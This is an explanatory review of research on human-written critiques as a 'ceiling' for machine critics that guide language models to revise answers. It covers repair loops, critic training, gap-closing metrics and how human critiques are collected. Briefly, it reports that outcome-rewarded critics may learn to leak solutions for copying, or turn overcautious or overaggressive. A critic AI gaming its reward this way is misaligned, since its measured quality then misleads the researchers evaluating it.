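# Human-written critiques as the ceiling for automated feedback in language model repair

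## How models repair answers from written critiques

Large language models can often fix a faulty answer when given a critique, a written comment on what is wrong with it. People can write critiques, and so can other language models, which researchers increasingly train for the purpose. To judge machine-written critiques, researchers often run the same repair with human-written ones, which they call gold feedback. They report the score of the resulting answers as an upper bound on what machine critics can achieve. Assessing that claim requires knowing how the repair works and what the critic contributes to it.

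### The repair loop

A repair has four steps. A model answers a question. A critic, which can be a person or a model, reads the question and answer and writes a critique. A reviser, usually a model, reads all three texts and writes a new answer. The new answer is then checked for correctness by comparing it with a stored solution, running software tests, or asking a human or machine judge.

Suppose a model is asked how much money a teacher with $25 will have left after buying 28 pens, which come in packs of six at $4 a pack. The model divides 28 by 6 to get 4.67 packs, multiplies by $4, and answers $6.33. The critic writes: "The shop will not sell two thirds of a pack. Work out how many whole packs the teacher has to buy before you calculate the cost." The reviser then calculates that five packs cost $20 and answers $5, which matches the stored solution. A critique that read "the answer should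 be $5" would have earned the same score, although the reviser would only have had to copy it. This problem, called answer leakage, makes a critic look better at diagnosing errors than it is. Critiques can also do damage when the first answer is correct, because the reviser might replace it with a wrong one if the critic objects.

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) write the critique as f = C(x, y₀) and the revised answer as yᵣ = R(x, y₀, f), where x is the question, y₀ the first answer, C the critic and R the reviser. The critic affects the revised answer only through f, so the answer's score reflects both the critic and the reviser. Comparing two critics therefore means little unless the reviser and the first answers stay the same.

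Experiments that compare critics often stop after one round, but working systems tend to keep going. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) built a loop for research mathematics in which one agent drafts and revises a proof while another criticizes each draft. They entered it in a challenge of ten research problems with no public solutions, and expert referees judged six of its proofs correct up to minor revisions. Without known answers to check against, the loop had to rely on the critic's approval, which was imperfect. The critic accepted one proof that the referees later rejected, and on another problem it rejected every draft of a proof that the referees found essentially correct. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026), on the busy beaver problem (how long simple programs can run before they halt), describes a similar loop, in which a proof is revised until two machine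 evaluators both give it full marks.

### One model in two roles

A single model can act as both critic and reviser. One prompt instructs it to find faults in an answer, and another gives it the critique and instructs it to rewrite the answer. In ProofCouncil, for example, GPT-5.5-Pro wrote the proofs and criticized them in separate calls.

The quality of a model's critique seems to depend a good deal on what else is in its context. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a model reviewing its own work in the same session tends to approve it, because its earlier reasoning anchors the judgment. A new session that received only the finished text did better, and there was no evidence that repeating the review in the old session helped. Schmitt and colleagues report a starker example from one problem, where a critic that could see earlier rounds accepted the proof seven times and a critic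 that could not see them rejected it each time. The referees agreed with the rejections. Rethlas, a proof-writing system described in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), therefore lets the proof writer keep its history, so that partial progress and dead ends carry over, but sends each new draft to a verifier that sees only the proof and its references.

Whether a model gains from reviewing its own work also depends on the model. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave 116 programming problems to two models and had each review its own drafts and the other's, without running the code. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the problems at first and 84.5% after reviewing its own drafts. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 91.4% both before and after reviewing its own, but its score fell to 82.8% when GPT-5.5 reviewed its drafts. The reviewer returned a corrected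 program without comments, so the drop could have come from bad diagnosis or bad rewriting, and the scores don't distinguish between the two.

Yang and colleagues separated the critic's effect from the reviser's. They varied the size of the critic while holding the other models fixed, then did the same for the reviser, on five tasks from meeting planning to code optimization. With models from the Qwen3 family, changing the critic's size moved the planning score by at most 9 points, but changing the reviser's size moved it by 32. On code optimization the figures were 4 and 50. The smallest critic (0.6 billion parameters, against 32 billion for the largest) still improved on revision without any critique by roughly 4 to 11 points on average, depending on the task. A weak reviser can thus hide most of the difference between a good critic and a poor one.

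### How machine critics learn

The simplest way to automate critique is to prompt an ordinary model to criticize an answer, but this often helps little on hard problems. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, had a coding model criticize and revise its own solutions to competition problems, and the share it solved rose only from 7.88% to 8.36%. Researchers have therefore turned to training critics, using two main methods.

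One way to train a critic is by imitation. The developer collects questions, answers and critiques, and trains the model to produce the critique when given the question and the answer. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale with human critiques. More than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries wrote comments of two to ten sentences on model answers, and other annotators edited some of the answers in response. The researchers used this data to train one model as a critic and another as a reviser. Adding the pair to an existing model raised its score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 85.0 to 87.0, while using the untrained model in both roles gave 84.6. These differences are within the reported uncertainty, although a weaker starting model gained over 12 points. Imitation also led the reviser to return about 30% of answers unchanged,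 even where the critique named clear problems. Human editors leave most of a text alone, so a model trained on their edits can resemble them by copying the answer.

Developers can also have a stronger model write the critiques instead of people. For *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote over a million training examples, each with a score, a reason for the score and a separate instruction on what to change. The trained critic, which also writes the revision, improved 73% of answers. GPT-5 also judged whether the answers had improved, so the figure partly reflects how well the critic had learned to match GPT-5's judgments.

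A critic trained by imitation learns to write critiques that resemble its training examples. It can instead be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward the attempts that earned more. Here the reward depends on whether the revision succeeds. Xie and colleagues explain that this is useful because it is hard to measure a critique's quality directly but easy to check whether the revised program passes its tests. Their method samples several critiques of the same faulty program, has a fixed reviser act on each, and reinforces the critiques whose revisions did better than the group's average. The resulting critic raised the share of solved problems from 7.88% to 11.76% in one round and to 15.15% in three. An earlier version, trained only to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to the test results,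 reached 8.36%, repairing 3.5% of the solutions and breaking 3.0%.

Rewarding a critic only for the revision also causes problems. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, tested several such rewards on school mathematics. When the critic was rewarded simply for a correct final answer, it became too cautious and tended to leave wrong answers uncorrected. When it received a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for preserving a right one, it became too aggressive and spoiled right answers. In neither case had the critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the researchers trained that judgment first and rewarded successful revisions afterwards.

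Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) arrived at much the same design in *RefCritic*, and their experiments show that a critic trained by imitation can judge answers well without helping much to correct them. They first trained a critic on about 10,000 critiques from a larger model. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, this critic judged 80.6% of answers correctly, against 51.8% for the untrained model. Yet only 15.0% of answers revised using its critiques were correct, barely more than the 14.4% of first answers. The critiques often located an error but gave vague advice, or reached the right verdict by poor reasoning.

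The second stage was reinforcement learning with a reward in two parts:

reward = J + λF

J is 1 if the critic's verdict on the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. F is the share of correct answers among eight revisions that the reviser writes from the same critique. It counts only when the first answer was wrong and the critic recognized this. λ is the weight on F. With λ at 1, a critic in the pen example would earn 1 + 5/8 if it rejects the answer of $6.33 and five of the eight revisions are correct. It would earn nothing if it approves the answer. Because generating eight revisions per critique takes a lot of compute, Tang and colleagues kept λ at 0 for the first 600 training steps and set it to 1 for another 300. The table shows the percentage of AIME 2025 problems solved after one round, with two different models as the reviser.

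| Critic | Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 14.4 | 49.1 |
| The same model, untrained | 14.5 | 50.0 |
| Trained by imitation | 15.0 | 51.3 |
| Then rewarded for correct verdicts | 18.5 | 55.1 |
| Then also rewarded for successful revisions | 21.2 | 56.3 |

The main results are gains of about 7 points, but much of that improvement came before training included a reward for revisions. In these tests the reviser acts only when the critic rejects an answer, so more accurate verdicts help on their own because the reviser leaves more right answers unchanged and revises more wrong ones. The Qwen critic reached 19.6 when the researchers gave it the extra training without the reward for revisions, and the reward added another 1.6 points. On science questions outside mathematics, the final critics added less than a point.

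Tang and colleagues screened their imitation data for critiques that gave away solutions, but their reward does not penalize this. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, warn that on short, single-step tasks, the best strategy for a critic trained on task outcomes may be to solve the problem and tell the other model to copy the solution. They trained their critic on longer tasks, where an agent searches for evidence over many steps and the critic comments midway. The agent's success rate on one set of questions rose from 21.6% to 46.9%, and the critic also helped three other models that were not used in its training.

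All of this depends on an outcome that a program can check. For open-ended writing, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses a machine judge instead and compares three rewards: one for the quality of the critique judged on its own, one for whether the new answer is better than the old one, and one for both together.

### Three uses of human critiques

RefCritic neither trains its critic on human critiques nor compares it with them. Its results show how much the critic improves a given reviser's answers, but not how much a competent person's critiques would have improved them. Measuring that would require human critiques as a baseline, whereas HelpSteer3 used them as training data.

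Human critiques can serve as a comparison condition. The researcher gives them to the same reviser, working on the same faulty answers, and scores the revisions in the same way. The resulting score is the human-critique ceiling. Human critiques can also serve as an answer key, in which case each is called a reference critique. The researcher checks whether the machine critic raised the points that a person raised, and no answers are revised. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the HelpSteer3 critiques, which have also served as examples to imitate, in this second way. It gave a model in training a bonus when its critique agreed closely enough with the human one.

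The focus here is on human critiques used as a comparison condition or an answer key, because both uses make them a standard for judging machines. In training data, a careless comment among tens of thousands of examples adds a little noise, but in a comparison condition it lowers the ceiling and makes the machine look better than it should. In an answer key, an omission can cause a valid machine critique to be marked wrong. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) documents this problem for machine reviews of scientific papers. The HelpSteer3 team collected three to five critiques per answer and kept the three whose ratings agreed best, because it had found that the outliers tended to be wrong.

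Human critiques became the ceiling for two practical reasons. First, people seemed to be good at critiquing when models were not. *RL4F* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2023), which reported gold feedback as an upper bound, said that humans "can reliably critique each other" and that machines lacked the ability. It could draw on critiques of summaries that Saunders and colleagues had crowd-sourced in 2022. Second, human critiques were too slow and expensive for deployment, where a model may produce answers faster than anyone can read them. A laboratory could pay for a few hundred or a few thousand critiques to test a machine critic, but it could not have a person critique every answer.

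## What the ceiling bounds and how to compute the gap

RL4F is useful for working out what the ceiling means because Akyürek and colleagues published scores for no-critique revision, several machine critics and gold feedback side by side. Its models are obsolete, but its design is still in use. *ProCrit* (2026) also trains a sarcasm detector's critic by rewarding it when a frozen model's revision improves. Polezhaev and colleagues describe another 2026 successor, Advisor Models, in which a small model learned to advise a cheap model and could then also advise frontier models.

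### How RL4F works

RL4F pairs a small critic, T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, with a large reviser, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reviser's weights stay fixed, and it learns each task from one to six worked examples in its prompt.

The critic trains first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward that measures how closely GPT-3's revision matches a reference answer. The second stage needs only questions with reference answers, which are usually more plentiful than critiques.

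For action plans and summaries, the reward is the mean of three ROUGE scores, which measure how much wording two texts share:

reward = (ROUGE-1 + ROUGE-2 + ROUGE-L) / 3

ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. For alphabetization the reward is

reward = 1 − d / max(n, m)

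where n and m are the lengths of the revised list and the correct list, and d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements of words that turns one into the other. If the correct list is "book, greek, house, mug" and the revision omits "mug", then d is 1, the longer list has four words, and the reward is 0.75.

The plans came from *Interscript* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021), a dataset that pairs a model's faulty plans for everyday goals, such as putting on a costume, with people's comments on them. GPT-3 read a plan and a critique (for example, "You need to have music to play musical chairs") and replied with one edit that inserted, removed or moved a step. The dataset was small, with 253 training and 169 test examples. The summaries came from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Each one answers a question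 about a passage, such as how a character feels about his life, and the test set has 2,658 examples. In the alphabetization task, GPT-3 sorted lists of 3 to 12 English words, and the test used 1,000 lists.

Akyürek and colleagues compared RL4F and gold feedback with three other conditions. In no-critique revision, GPT-3 received only the words "Improve the answer." The second condition used the critic after imitation learning but before reinforcement learning. The third, MemPrompt, looks up a stored human critique of a similar earlier question. Besides ROUGE, the first table uses BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's internal representations of their words, and BLEURT, a learned measure of similarity whose scores can be negative.

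| Measure | No-critique revision | Critic after imitation | MemPrompt | RL4F | Gold feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans: BLEURT | −1.07 | −1.02 | −1.18 | −0.92 | −0.69 |
| Plans: BERTScore | 86.97 | 86.99 | 87.45 | 87.23 | 89.56 |
| Plans: ROUGE-1 | 15.8 | 19.4 | 16.9 | 22.1 | 40.7 |
| Plans: ROUGE-2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 6.8 |
| Plans: ROUGE-L | 15.5 | 18.5 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 39.1 |
| Summaries: BLEURT | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
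| Summaries: BERTScore | 93.1 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| Summaries: ROUGE-1 | 54.3 | 53.2 | 48.8 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| Summaries: ROUGE-2 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 40.4 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Summaries: ROUGE-L | 50.9 | 50.7 | 45.6 | 52.6 | 55.8 |

RL4F beat no-critique revision on every measure except ROUGE-2 for plans, where the two tied. Gold feedback did much better on plans and modestly better on summaries. MemPrompt beat RL4F on two of the measures for plans, partly because seven test cases were near copies of training cases (with "food" in place of "noodle", for instance), so MemPrompt could retrieve a critique that fitted.

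On alphabetization, the second measure in the table is the reward defined above.

| Source of critique | Lists sorted correctly (%) | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 63.7 | 0.91 |
| None (GPT-3 retrained on the task) | 55.3 | 0.89 |
| MemPrompt | 57.8 | 0.89 |
| No-critique revision | 65.9 | 0.92 |
| Critic after imitation | 38.9 | 0.82 |
| RL4F | 66.1 | 0.92 |
| Gold feedback | 75.9 | 0.94 |

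The critic trained only by imitation made GPT-3's sorting much worse. It had been trained on artificial sorting errors that did not resemble GPT-3's. In one sample, it flagged the position of "melted" in a correctly sorted list, and GPT-3 moved the word to the wrong place. Reinforcement learning reversed this harm, but revisions guided by the resulting critic were barely better than revisions made without a critique.

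### The share of the gap closed

RL4F's gap on alphabetization is 75.9 − 66.1 = 9.8 points. Whether that is a lot depends on how much room there was for improvement in the first place. The share of the gap closed takes this into account:

share = (M − B) / (H − B)

M is the score with machine critiques, H is the score with human critiques, and B is the score of a baseline. A critic that does no better than the baseline gets 0%, and one that matches human critiques gets 100%.

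The same formula is common in research on weak-to-strong generalization, which trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Burns and colleagues introduced it to that field in 2023 as "performance gap recovered". *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which B is the weak model's score and H is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. Some studies now use it as their main result. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in a week, and a team of AI agents then recovered 97%. These figures are comparable because both were measured with the same weak model and ceiling.

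Comparisons of critics have no such agreed baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Akyürek and colleagues did not report any shares, so those below are new calculations from their published scores for correctly sorted lists. All of them use the same RL4F critic's score of 66.1%. The first baseline comes from their appendix, where GPT-3 critiqued its own lists and then revised them.

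| Baseline | Baseline score (%) | Share of the gap closed by RL4F |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's critiques of its own lists | 21.6 | 82% |
| Critic after imitation | 38.9 | 74% |
| First answers | 63.7 | 20% |
| No-critique revision | 65.9 | 2% |

A little algebra explains the pattern. The share still to be closed is

1 − share = (H − M) / (H − B)

The numerator is the gap, which is 9.8 points whatever the baseline. A worse baseline makes the denominator larger, so any critic that falls short of gold feedback looks better against it. Someone could therefore get a flattering number by using a sufficiently harmful critic as the baseline.

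No-critique revision is the most informative of the four baselines because it removes the gain from having another try. RL4F raised GPT-3's score by 2.4 points over its first answers, but GPT-3 gained 2.2 of those points when told only to improve the answer. Comparing RL4F with the imitation-trained critic also shows what reinforcement learning added, but the difference of 27.2 points expresses that better than a share does.

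A reader can recompute the share from any baseline if the paper prints M, B and H. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) similarly recommends reporting the score of random play alongside the gap between a game-playing agent's scores on familiar and unfamiliar levels. On unfamiliar levels, one agent in that paper scored 5.1 times as high as random play when it sampled its moves, but lower than random play when it always took the move it rated highest.

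### The choice of metric

The metric matters too. The next table keeps no-critique revision as the baseline and again gives new calculations from the published scores.

| Metric | Plans | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 39% | 8% |
| BERTScore | 10% | 45% |
| ROUGE-1 | 25% | 20% |
| ROUGE-2 | 0% | 51% |
| ROUGE-L | 25% | 35% |

On summaries, RL4F closed either almost none of the gap or about half of it, depending on the metric. Only the BLEURT result for summaries suggests that RL4F, which was trained on ROUGE, learned to improve that metric in particular. BERTScore, which was not used in training, gives nearly the highest share of the gap closed for summaries, and BLEURT gives the highest share for plans.

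Two studies that report shares on different metrics can't settle which critic is better, even though dividing by H − B cancels the units. Two metrics would give the same share if one were the other multiplied by a constant or with a constant added, but these metrics respond to different features of a text. A revision might recover much of a reference summary's wording and still get the main fact wrong, and a metric that is sensitive to the fact will put it further from the ceiling than one that measures shared wording.

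### When the share misleads

The share magnifies noise because it is divided by H − B. An error of one point in M moves the share by 1 / (H − B). On alphabetization, gold feedback is 10 points above no-critique revision, so each point of error changes the share by 10 percentage points. RL4F beat no-critique revision there by only two lists out of 1,000, and ten more correct lists would have raised its share from 2% to 12%. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), an uncertainty of 0.009 in a model's accuracy became 0.042 in its share. The share is less noisy on the plans because gold feedback is much further above no-critique revision. RL4F's ROUGE-1 score had a standard deviation of 0.5 across five runs, which moves the share by only about 2 percentage points, although the small test set adds further uncertainty.

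Rounding can have the same effect. The 8% for summaries on BLEURT depends on the difference between scores of 0.09 and 0.10. With unrounded scores, the share could be anywhere from 0% to about 15%. Careful researchers would resample the test questions many times, recompute M, B and H together each time, and report the resulting range of shares.

The formula is not meaningful when gold feedback fails to beat the baseline. Suppose no-critique revision scores 80, gold feedback 78 and a machine critic 77. The share is −3 / −2, or 150%, even though the critic did worse than both. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats the measure as invalid in such cases and prints a dash. For critiques, this result deserves more attention than a dash because it means the human critiques did not help this reviser, so there is no gap worth closing.

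Shares above 100% can also be genuine. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model solved 11.4% of a set of mathematics problems and the ceiling model solved 19.6%. The best model trained on weak labels solved 21.8%, a share of 127%. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), one training method beat its ceiling by only 0.11 points on average. This can happen because the ceiling in each case was the score of one model after one course of training, and other training could do better.

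### Why the human score is a lower bound

The human-critique ceiling has the same weakness. It isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound, because automated feedback could be better than a person's critique.

Take one question, one faulty answer and a fixed reviser. Let F be the set of critiques that the experiment permits, and let S(f) be the score of the revised answer after the reviser reads critique f. If the reviser's output varies from run to run, S(f) is the average over runs. The best score that any critic could reach is then

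S* = the maximum of S(f) over all f in F

The human critique h belongs to F, so

S(h) ≤ S*

The inequality still holds after averaging over all the test answers, so the gold feedback score is a lower bound on the best possible score. A machine critique m from the same set also satisfies S(m) ≤ S*, but the argument does not show that S(m) is below S(h).

In the pen example, a person might write "You can't buy part of a pack", after which the reviser gets the sum right six times in ten. A machine might write "Round 4.67 up to a whole number before multiplying by $4", and the reviser might succeed nine times in ten. Both critiques identify the same mistake, but the machine's is easier for this reviser to act on. With these invented numbers, it exceeds the "upper bound" by 30 percentage points. Reinforcement learning optimizes for this kind of advantage, whereas human critics usually can't test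 several versions on the model. The advantage may not last, because a different reviser may respond better to different wording. The method in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* therefore keeps updating the critic as the reviser improves.

Akyürek and colleagues can't have meant "upperbound" strictly, since they hoped to "reach, and eventually exceed, human-level critique performance". The word was a reasonable description of what they expected from critics in 2023, but it becomes a problem when a later reader takes a score near the ceiling to mean that little is left to gain.

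Some evidence from the time suggested that one critique per answer leaves room for improvement. Saunders and colleagues had a model write several critiques of a summary, picked the one that the model rated most helpful, and used it for the revision. Choosing from more critiques seemed to give better revisions, though the results were noisy. The same could well be true of human critiques, since the best of five people's critiques should usually beat the first person's. Saunders and colleagues also found that people who could see a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, so an unaided critic probably misses flaws that a reviser could have fixed.

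### Which critiques the experiment permits

S* depends on F and is useless if F is defined carelessly. If a critique may contain the correct answer, the best critique is the answer itself, and S* will be close to 100% for any reviser that can copy it. *RL4F* used no such critiques in its alphabetization templates, but other work does. One kind of feedback in *Critique-GRPO* (2025) states that the solution is incorrect and gives the right answer, 7/25, which is an extreme form of answer leakage.

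Many critiques fall between only pointing out an error and giving the full answer. Saunders and colleagues wrote programs to criticize answers to artificial problems. For sums, the program named a wrong digit and gave its correct value, which reveals part of the answer. For logic puzzles in which the model had to make every clause of a formula true, it named a clause that was still false and left the repair to the reviser. Either rule for how much to reveal is acceptable, but they produce ceilings with different meanings, so the gap between human and machine critics means little unless both follow the same rule.

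An experimenter should therefore set rules for critiques before collecting any, mainly whether they may propose a correction or quote the answer, how long they may be, and how many flaws they may cover. Saunders and colleagues told their labelers to confine each critique to one issue. Tandon and colleagues asked for the single most important error in each plan, though they found about two mistakes per plan when they checked 30 generated plans themselves. A machine critic allowed to list every flaw could exceed a ceiling built from such critiques without being any better than a person at finding flaws. The number of rounds matters for the same reason. When RL4F's critic kept commenting on the alphabetized lists, GPT-3 corrected up to seven more of them, but gold feedback had only one round, so its 75.9% is not a ceiling for the longer procedure.

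### Where RL4F's gold critiques came from

The gold feedback for alphabetization in RL4F was probably not human-written, although the main text describes it that way. To train the critic, Akyürek and colleagues took correctly sorted lists, used a script to introduce one error into some of them, and filled in a template such as "The word house is missing" or "The word greek is placed in an incorrect position." In the test, GPT-3 produced the faulty lists itself, and some contained several errors. The paper does not explain how they obtained gold critiques for these lists. They do mention using synthetic critiques where they had no human ones, so the most likely source is a script that compared each list with the sorted version.

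If so, the 75.9% is a score for oracle feedback, and the 2% share compares RL4F with a program that had access to the answer. The score is low for such a program, perhaps partly because each template mentions only one error. GPT-3 was also an unreliable reviser. In one sample, RL4F's critic correctly pointed out that "injustice" had replaced "unjust", but GPT-3 left the list unchanged.

Saunders and colleagues had human labelers critique the summaries. Each labeler worked through a summary's flaws in order of importance, writing a critique of each flaw and then a revision that addressed it, building on the previous revision. On their project page, Akyürek and colleagues describe the reference summaries used for scoring only as "human-written", which could mean the labelers' revisions or summaries written from scratch. The scores suggest they were the revisions. Even without a critique, GPT-3's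 output reached a ROUGE-2 of 46, which means that nearly half of the adjacent word pairs matched. Independently written summaries of a passage rarely match that closely, but an edited summary keeps much of the original's wording.

This would give gold feedback an advantage unrelated to the critiques' quality. Suppose a summary gets a character's motive wrong and leaves out the ending. The labeler criticizes the motive and corrects it in the reference. A machine critic points out the missing ending, and GPT-3 adds it. The new summary is better, but its extra sentence has no counterpart in the reference, so its ROUGE score may fall. The labeler's critique avoids this penalty because the reference contains the change it describes.

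The same problem is clearer in the plans. In the public release, allenai's *Interscript*, each critique comes with the edit that carries it out. One annotator objected to pulling in a chair that was already pushed in, and the matching edit removes the step "pull chair in". Akyürek and colleagues had GPT-3 produce such edits. The low ROUGE scores suggest that they compared these with reference edits, since two versions of a whole plan would share most of their words. If so, a machine critic that picked a different but equally real mistake would lead GPT-3 to an edit that barely resembled the reference. Some test examples had up to four references, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

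Tandon and colleagues also showed the annotators a reference plan next to the faulty one and asked which was worse and why, to keep them from objecting to plans that were merely unusual, such as reaching the zoo by taxi. The annotators could therefore find mistakes by comparing the two plans, while RL4F's critic was given only the faulty one. Gold feedback's large lead on plans, 40.7 against 22.1 on ROUGE-1, thus reflects extra information and matching references as well as better criticism.

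Three annotators criticized each plan in the dataset, so an experimenter could estimate how much the match between critique and edit matters. They could give GPT-3 one person's critique and score the result only against another person's edit. If the score fell well below 40.7, much of gold feedback's lead would come from agreeing with the reference about which mistake to fix.

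## Collecting the human critiques

RL4F took its human critiques from other projects, and some of them had advantages unrelated to the quality of the criticism. Someone who collects new critiques can avoid this by deciding in advance who writes them, what the critics see, how long they have, how many people criticize each answer, and how to combine the results. These decisions can move the ceiling by as much as the gap between human and automated critiques.

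### A study with 16 programmers

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) suspected that models often fail to fix their own programs because their critiques are poor. GPT-3.5 repaired 4.7% of its faulty programs with its own critiques and 11.5% with critiques from GPT-4. The researchers then collected critiques from people to find out how much GPT-4 would gain from better feedback.

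The researchers picked 20 tasks from APPS, a collection of Python problems that come with tests, and two failing GPT-4 programs for each task. For each of the 40 programs, two people wrote one critique each and GPT-4 wrote two. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from every critique, which made 2,000 repairs based on human critiques and 2,000 based on its own. The table shows the percentage of repairs that passed all the tests.

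| Difficulty | Tasks | GPT-4 critiques | Human critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 14 | 42.6 | 62.2 |
| Interview | 3 | 19.3 | 45.7 |
| Competition | 3 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| All | 20 | 33.3 | 52.6 |

Olausson and colleagues also read all the critiques and judged 7 of the 80 human ones obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. They read quickly, so both counts may be too low. Only two human critiques contained code or pseudocode, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have done better with the human critiques by copying code from them.

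Some human critiques were only partly right. One program had to split a pile of cards between two players as evenly as possible, but it wrongly considered giving one player all of them. A participant spotted this, but suggested setting the initial smallest difference to negative infinity. No difference is smaller than that, so the revised program would always print negative infinity. A second person could catch such mistakes before the experiment starts. But dropping critiques because their repairs failed would raise the ceiling by selecting on the result.

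### Who writes them

The participants were 15 graduate students and one machine learning engineer. Each critiqued five programs, which the researchers chose to suit that person's experience with Python and competitive programming. The 52.6% figure is therefore a ceiling for capable students on programs at their level, and professional competitive programmers might well have set a higher one.

Even among experts, the choice of critic matters. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from human and machine reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. On average, 48.2% of the best reviewer's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, against 36.2% of the worst reviewer's. For correctness alone, the figures were 92.3%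 and 79.1%. The same scientists picked the reviewers and rated their criticisms, so these differences partly count one judgment twice. Still, they show how much the human standard can depend on which reviewer sets it. Gemini 3.0 Pro met all three criteria in 50.2% of its criticisms, about level with the best reviewers and 14 percentage points above the worst.

Experts also notice different things. In the same study, a second human reviewer raised only about a quarter of the points in the first one's review. Experts also vary in how many problems they list. *PRAIB* (2026) counted the weaknesses listed in 804 human reviews of machine learning papers and found an average of 5.6, with a standard deviation of 4.4 and a range from 0 to 40. Some of that spread comes from differences between the papers, but a critic who lists two problems will give a reviser very different material from one who lists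 twelve.

Crowdworkers need more screening. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues required annotators working on science and coding questions to have relevant qualifications, such as a degree in a related field or experience as a software engineer. Each annotator read two answers to the same question before finalizing either critique, which discouraged harsh comments about minor faults.

Ordinary users are the cheapest source, because they comment on answers without being asked. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied such comments in two collections of real conversations. Some users explained how to correct an answer, but others only said that it was wrong or rephrased the question. The researchers gave users' complaints to a stronger model, had it write new answers, and compared these with answers it wrote from scratch. On one collection, a scoring model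 that could see the complaint rated the answers written using the complaint higher only 48% of the time. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which real users' comments raised the rate of resolved problems by 16 to 27% over the baselines.

Some of the disagreement may be due to differences in how much users write. In *Cognitive Twins* (2026), people corrected a model's description of their thinking, and those who wrote longer and more complex corrections got larger improvements. Researchers who take gold feedback from chat logs should therefore expect a low ceiling unless they select the comments carefully, and they should publish their selection rule.

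These studies used different tasks, so they can't show how much critiques from experts, crowdworkers and users would differ on the same answers. Two code repair benchmarks include feedback at different skill levels, but their critics are simulated, so neither provides a human-critique ceiling. *ConvCodeWorld* (2025) has a language model write feedback as a novice and as an expert, and *FeedbackEval* (2025) has one imitate skilled and expert developers. *FeedbackEval*'s expert feedback also stays close to the correct solution, so it resembles oracle feedback more than a person's critique.

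To interpret the ceiling, a reader needs to know who the critics were. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications and how the researchers recruited them. Olausson and colleagues report the first two. All three would be useful in any gold-feedback comparison, as would the rule for assigning answers to critics.

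### What they see

Olausson's participants saw the task, the faulty program, and an error message with an input on which the program failed. They also saw two critiques by GPT-4, which they could use or ignore as long as their own explanation could stand alone. GPT-4 had the error message too, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But because participants saw the model critiques, the 52.6% is a ceiling for people assisted by GPT-4, and people working alone could have scored higher or lower. Saunders and colleagues had already found that model critiques help people notice more flaws, but a confident wrong explanation could also mislead them.

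The per-program results in the paper's appendix, used for all calculations from here on, allow a partial check. On 16 of the 40 programs, neither GPT-4 critique led to a passing repair. Human critiques of those programs led to 157 passing repairs out of 800, or 19.6%, so the participants were evidently doing more than choosing the better of two explanations. These 16 programs were selected because both GPT-4 critiques failed, though, and a third might have succeeded on some of them. On the other 24 programs, 74.6% of repairs passed with human critiques and 55.5% with GPT-4's. Participants could have gained some of that lead by recognizing which of GPT-4's explanations was right.

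Model assistance may also hide differences in skill between critics. In *RTMS* (2026), a study of people learning to debug, more experienced programmers did better overall, but the correlation was significant only in the group that received no automated feedback.

The cleanest solution is to show model critiques to a random half of the critics and report a separate ceiling for each half. If there is only enough money for one ceiling, the choice depends on what it is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues wanted human judgment, so they let annotators check facts online but banned language models. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares models with human experts at planning AI research, likewise barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Researchers who want the best critiques available today should let critics use the best model they can get, and call the result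 an assisted ceiling.

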